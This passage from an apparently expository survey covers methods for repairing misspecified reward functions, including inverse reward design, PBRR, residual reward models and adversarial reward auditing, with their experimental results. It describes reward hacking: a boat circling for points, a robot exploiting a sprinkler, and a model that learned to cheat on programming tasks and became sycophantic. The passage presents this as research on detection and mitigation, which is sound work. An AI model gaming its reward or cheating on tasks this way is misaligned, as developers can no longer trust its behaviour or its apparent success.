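In the experiments, robots that followed the proxy literally often drove into lava, while robots using inverse reward design largely avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors that had matched in training gave different readings for lava, one indicating the target and the other grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and no lava feature. The method still worked well if the proxy was a weighted sum of those numbers. If the proxy instead used a classifier's terrain labels, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could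 label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer next.

### Asking the designer more

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) asks the designer to choose between candidate reward functions by looking at the behaviour each one leads to. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 to avoid flying overnight. Her reward function penalises only price and stopovers, but the program picks the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot overnight flights.

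A well-chosen question, in which Alice picks between two candidate rewards, reveals the omission. One reward would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Both flights have a stopover, so neither is the best available. When Alice counts everything she cares about, the flights cost her 14 and 13 dollars, so she chooses the second reward. The program learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than 2 dollars to her. Her original reward could not have shown this, because it revealed only which flight she liked best.

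The program picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the true reward. It can also ask Alice to adjust one or two weights while it holds the others fixed. In tests on flight choice and navigation, after as few as five questions, small questions led to lower regret in new environments than repeated inverse reward design. However, the answers came from the same model of human choice that the program used to interpret them. Questions about the training environment also can't reveal the weight of a feature that never occurs there, such as lava.

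*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this gap with a program that looks for new environments where the designer's response would reveal most about the true reward. These tend to be cases where the current reward fails, and the designer then revises it. In a simplified driving task, the method improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than the alternatives. It requires a simulator and cannot reveal dangers that the simulator can't produce.

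The designer can write one reward that works in all the environments so far, or a separate one for each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) takes the second approach and combines the separate rewards by treating each as independent evidence about the true reward. This overstates the evidence if the designer makes the same mistake in every environment.

All these methods assume that a proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the environment it was written for. The assumption is false for a reward like the one that led the boat to circle for points, because the boat failed in the game the reward was meant for.

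### Correcting a proxy with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for proxies that fail even in training. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill call it preference-based reward repair (PBRR). It keeps the proxy and learns a correction g for each transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

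Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy several times each.
3. Ask people to compare every run of one policy with every run of the other.
4. Fit g again, using all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy can be crude, such as one learned by imitating a few demonstrations. It serves as a contrast to expose what the trained policy does wrong.

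A comparison that contradicts the proxy doesn't show which of the two runs has the wrong reward. Raising the reward of the preferred run would fit the answer as well as lowering the reward of the other. PBRR favours lowering, on the view that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It minimises

comparison loss + λ₁ · (average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs the proxy ranked correctly) + λ₂ · (average of g(preferred run)² over pairs it ranked wrongly)

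where g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run A. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second discourages changes where the original proxy already agrees with people. The third discourages changes to the preferred run when the proxy was wrong, which leaves lowering the other run as the cheapest way to fit the answer. Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties fade as such pairs accumulate.

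Suppose a delivery robot can choose among four routes. Its proxy overvalues the flower bed, and its reference policy always takes the main path.

| Route | True reward | Proxy | Flower bed lowered by 6 | Main path raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Main path | 4 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Back lane | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Car park | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Best route** | Back lane | Flower bed | Back lane | Main path |

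The robot first goes through the flower bed, but its owner prefers the main path. Raising the main path's reward or lowering the flower bed's would correct this. Either correction makes the main path's reward 1 higher than the flower bed's, so both have a comparison loss of 0.31. But at λ₂ = 1, raising the main path's reward adds a penalty of 36, and lowering the flower bed's adds none. PBRR therefore lowers the flower bed's reward, and the robot switches to the back lane, the best route. If PBRR had raised the main path's reward, the robot would have learned to copy the reference policy.

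One comparison is enough here because PBRR immediately tests the route that the proxy overvalues. A program that compared random pairs from 1,000 routes would need 500 comparisons on average to reach one that involved the flower bed.

The same example shows how a repair can stop too early. Suppose the car park's true reward is 20 instead of 2. In the second round, the owner prefers the back lane to the main path. That preference agrees with the proxy, so nothing changes and the robot never tries the car park. The paper includes a similar case in which PBRR beats the reference policy but never finds the best policy.

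### Two sets of theorems

The first set bounds PBRR's total regret over T rounds, counting the regret of both policies it compares. The bound grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. It matches the bound for an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues up to a constant factor.

The bounds assume that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have known limits, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also require an exploration step. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, the program must instead take the policies that could still be optimal and compare the two that differ most in uncertain features. Finding such a pair is impractical when neural networks represent the rewards. The researchers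 left this step out of their main experiments for that reason, so the regret bounds don't cover the version they tested there.

They did test the full version on three tiny problems with six states and three actions, and regret grew more slowly than √T. But they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty, because with the full margin the program would never have ruled out any policy. With the theorem's own constants and 95 percent confidence, the bound on regret after 50,000 rounds is still about 1,600 per round, although no policy in these problems can lose more than 12. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows, but its bound is too loose to be useful at this scale.

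The second set covers PBRR without the extra exploration. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes that:

- people never make mistakes, and always prefer the run with less regret relative to the best policy;
- they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other;
- the repaired reward agrees with all their answers, and the penalties eventually vanish.

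Under the repaired reward, every run of the trained policy has zero regret, so no run of the reference policy can have less. Because the repaired reward agrees with people about every pair made up of one run from each policy, the same ordering holds under the true reward. The result doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing or that it will be close to the best. If the reference policy acts at random, the result guarantees only that the trained policy does no worse than random. The experiments also depart from these assumptions by using noisy answers based on total reward and only a sample of runs.

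### Experiments with PBRR

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks from earlier work on reward hacking. A program generated all the answers from the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. The main results are averages over three random seeds for each method.

PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks within the number of comparisons allowed. After two corrections, it performed much better than the alternatives except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. It also outperformed its own reference policies. Six more seeds per method gave the same overall results. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the comparisons began.

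Both the choice of comparisons and the new loss contributed to PBRR's performance. With only the usual comparison loss, PBRR was less stable and had lower returns in every task. In the tomato task, it overvalued the squares that the reference policy visited and didn't explore the rest. Even with the new loss, other repair methods needed more comparisons than PBRR, except in the traffic task.

The amount of feedback is a practical concern. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At 30 seconds per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person 52 hours. Real people might also be less consistent than the simulated ones, and performance in the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. The researchers also tuned the networks' settings, for both PBRR and the competing methods,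 on data that a real developer would not have, because it included runs of a policy trained on the true reward.

A poor reference policy hurt PBRR less than a useless proxy did. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference. PBRR could also repair proxies that undervalued good behaviour, though this took more comparisons in the tomato task. But when the initial proxy was a random neural network, PBRR did not get close to the best return in the tomato task.

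### Residual reward models

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but fits it with the ordinary comparison loss and doesn't use a reference policy. The initial reward can come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations. In eight simulated robotics tasks with ten seeds each, the method learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

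The initial reward also made learning less sensitive to wrong answers. The table shows how often a simulated robot successfully pressed a button after training.

| Wrong answers | No initial reward | Hand-written reward | Reward from a language model | Reward from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

Five volunteers also supplied 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster with an initial reward. This evidence is modest, but it comes from real people, unlike the PBRR results.

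In the PBRR experiments, residual reward models did much worse, which the researchers attribute to poor exploration. In the tomato task, the proxy reward leads the robot to a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. People then compare runs that all head for the sprinkler, and prefer those that pass more tomatoes on the way. The correction raises the reward along that route, so the robot keeps taking it and never finds the other tomatoes. The researchers suspect the robotics tasks were easier because their initial rewards led towards the real goal.

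That can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues succeeded even when they reversed the sign of the initial reward. Their correction network receives the initial reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. No such simple rule undoes the sprinkler error. The correction is also limited to between −1 and 1, while the initial reward has a standard deviation of 1, so if the initial reward misranks two steps by more than 2, no correction can reverse their order.

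### Repairing, relearning or constraining

Each strategy depends on something different being roughly right.

| Strategy | What it needs | What must be roughly right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Proxy and its training environments | The proxy's behaviour in training | Avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad |
| PBRR | Proxy, reference policy, comparisons | Part of the proxy, and people's answers | Can stop short of the best policy |
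| Residual reward model | Proxy, comparisons | Where the proxy leads the policy | Can keep exploring the wrong region |
| Learning from scratch | Many comparisons | Coverage of what the new policy will do | Can reward means instead of ends |
| Constraining the policy | Proxy, reference policy | The reference policy | Can't safely move far from it |

Learning from scratch avoids the proxy's errors but also discards what the proxy got right. In the tomato task, a reward function learned from 1,800 comparisons gave the robot reward whenever it stood on a tomato square, because people had preferred runs that visited more of them. The robot therefore stayed on one square, even though the true reward counts only the first visit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that more data does not always solve this kind of problem. If people's answers reflect where a step leads as well as its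 immediate reward, the learned reward can count the future twice. In the paper's example, the resulting policy loses 1 per step, even though the best policy gains on average.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, reduce the work of relearning a reward function by removing the need to run policies. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown. A program then generates combinations of these features and requests comparisons between them. On the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks, the learned rewards matched the true reward's ranking of behaviour more closely than rewards written directly by a language model did. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the true reward often did not improve the rewards it wrote. However,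 if the proposed features omit something important, more comparisons cannot recover it.

Constraining the policy with an occupancy penalty needs no new answers from people, so it is the natural first step when a good reference policy exists. In the PBRR experiments it did worse than repair, even with the type and strength of penalty chosen using the true reward. The reference policies there were too weak for the method to work well. The result might differ in a hospital with an established treatment policy.

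A developer can also repair the policy directly, either by hill climbing on its loss bound or by retraining it. For language models, *IR³* (2026) infers the reward that a trained model appears to pursue and splits it into a clean part and a part that reflects reward hacking. The developer can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part, cap it, or train on the model's own clean responses. All four options depend on an accurate split, since retraining would reinforce any exploit left in the clean part.

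### Evidence that a repair is complete

Agreement with the comparisons collected so far is weak evidence that a repair has worked, because further optimisation can lead the policy to behaviour that nobody has compared. The number of comparisons can also exaggerate how much of the policy's behaviour has been checked. The 361 comparisons in a round of the traffic task involve only 19 runs of the trained policy. If none of the 19 shows a particular failure, its true frequency could still be as high as 15 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 runs without the failure.

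A fresh test of this kind applies to only one policy, but a repaired reward also has to work when someone trains another policy on it, perhaps for longer. The PBRR paper tested this with new random seeds. Longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the glucose task the true return eventually fell. The paper recommends training a new policy for only as long as the policies used during the repair were trained. A reward that needs this restriction still contains errors that a policy can exploit.

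Some remaining errors do not need fixing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which errors affect a policy during training. Giving too low a reward to a mediocre response can help, because training may otherwise get stuck on it. Errors on responses that the initial policy almost never gives have little effect, but the proof of this holds only for a limited amount of training. In a simple case with an error of size 1, keeping the change in the policy below 1 percent requires such responses to have an initial probability below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that threshold to about one in 24 billion. The theorem covers a simplified model and its condition may be stricter than necessary, but it allows for errors that are harmless in a short training run and harmful in a longer one, as in the glucose task.

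For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses is a poor measure of a repair. Shang and colleagues give more weight to the mistakes most likely to misdirect training. Their measures usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score a learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 runs matches the true reward's ranking. This requires knowing the true reward. The runs also come from policies trained on the true reward, so they may not include the exploits that a policy trained on the learned reward would find.

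A more direct test is to search for those exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Detectors trained in one area helped suppress exploits in others. A developer could run such a search on a repaired reward for longer than the planned training. Any exploit found would show that the repair is incomplete, though a search that finds none may have missed exploits that a stronger model or a longer search would find.
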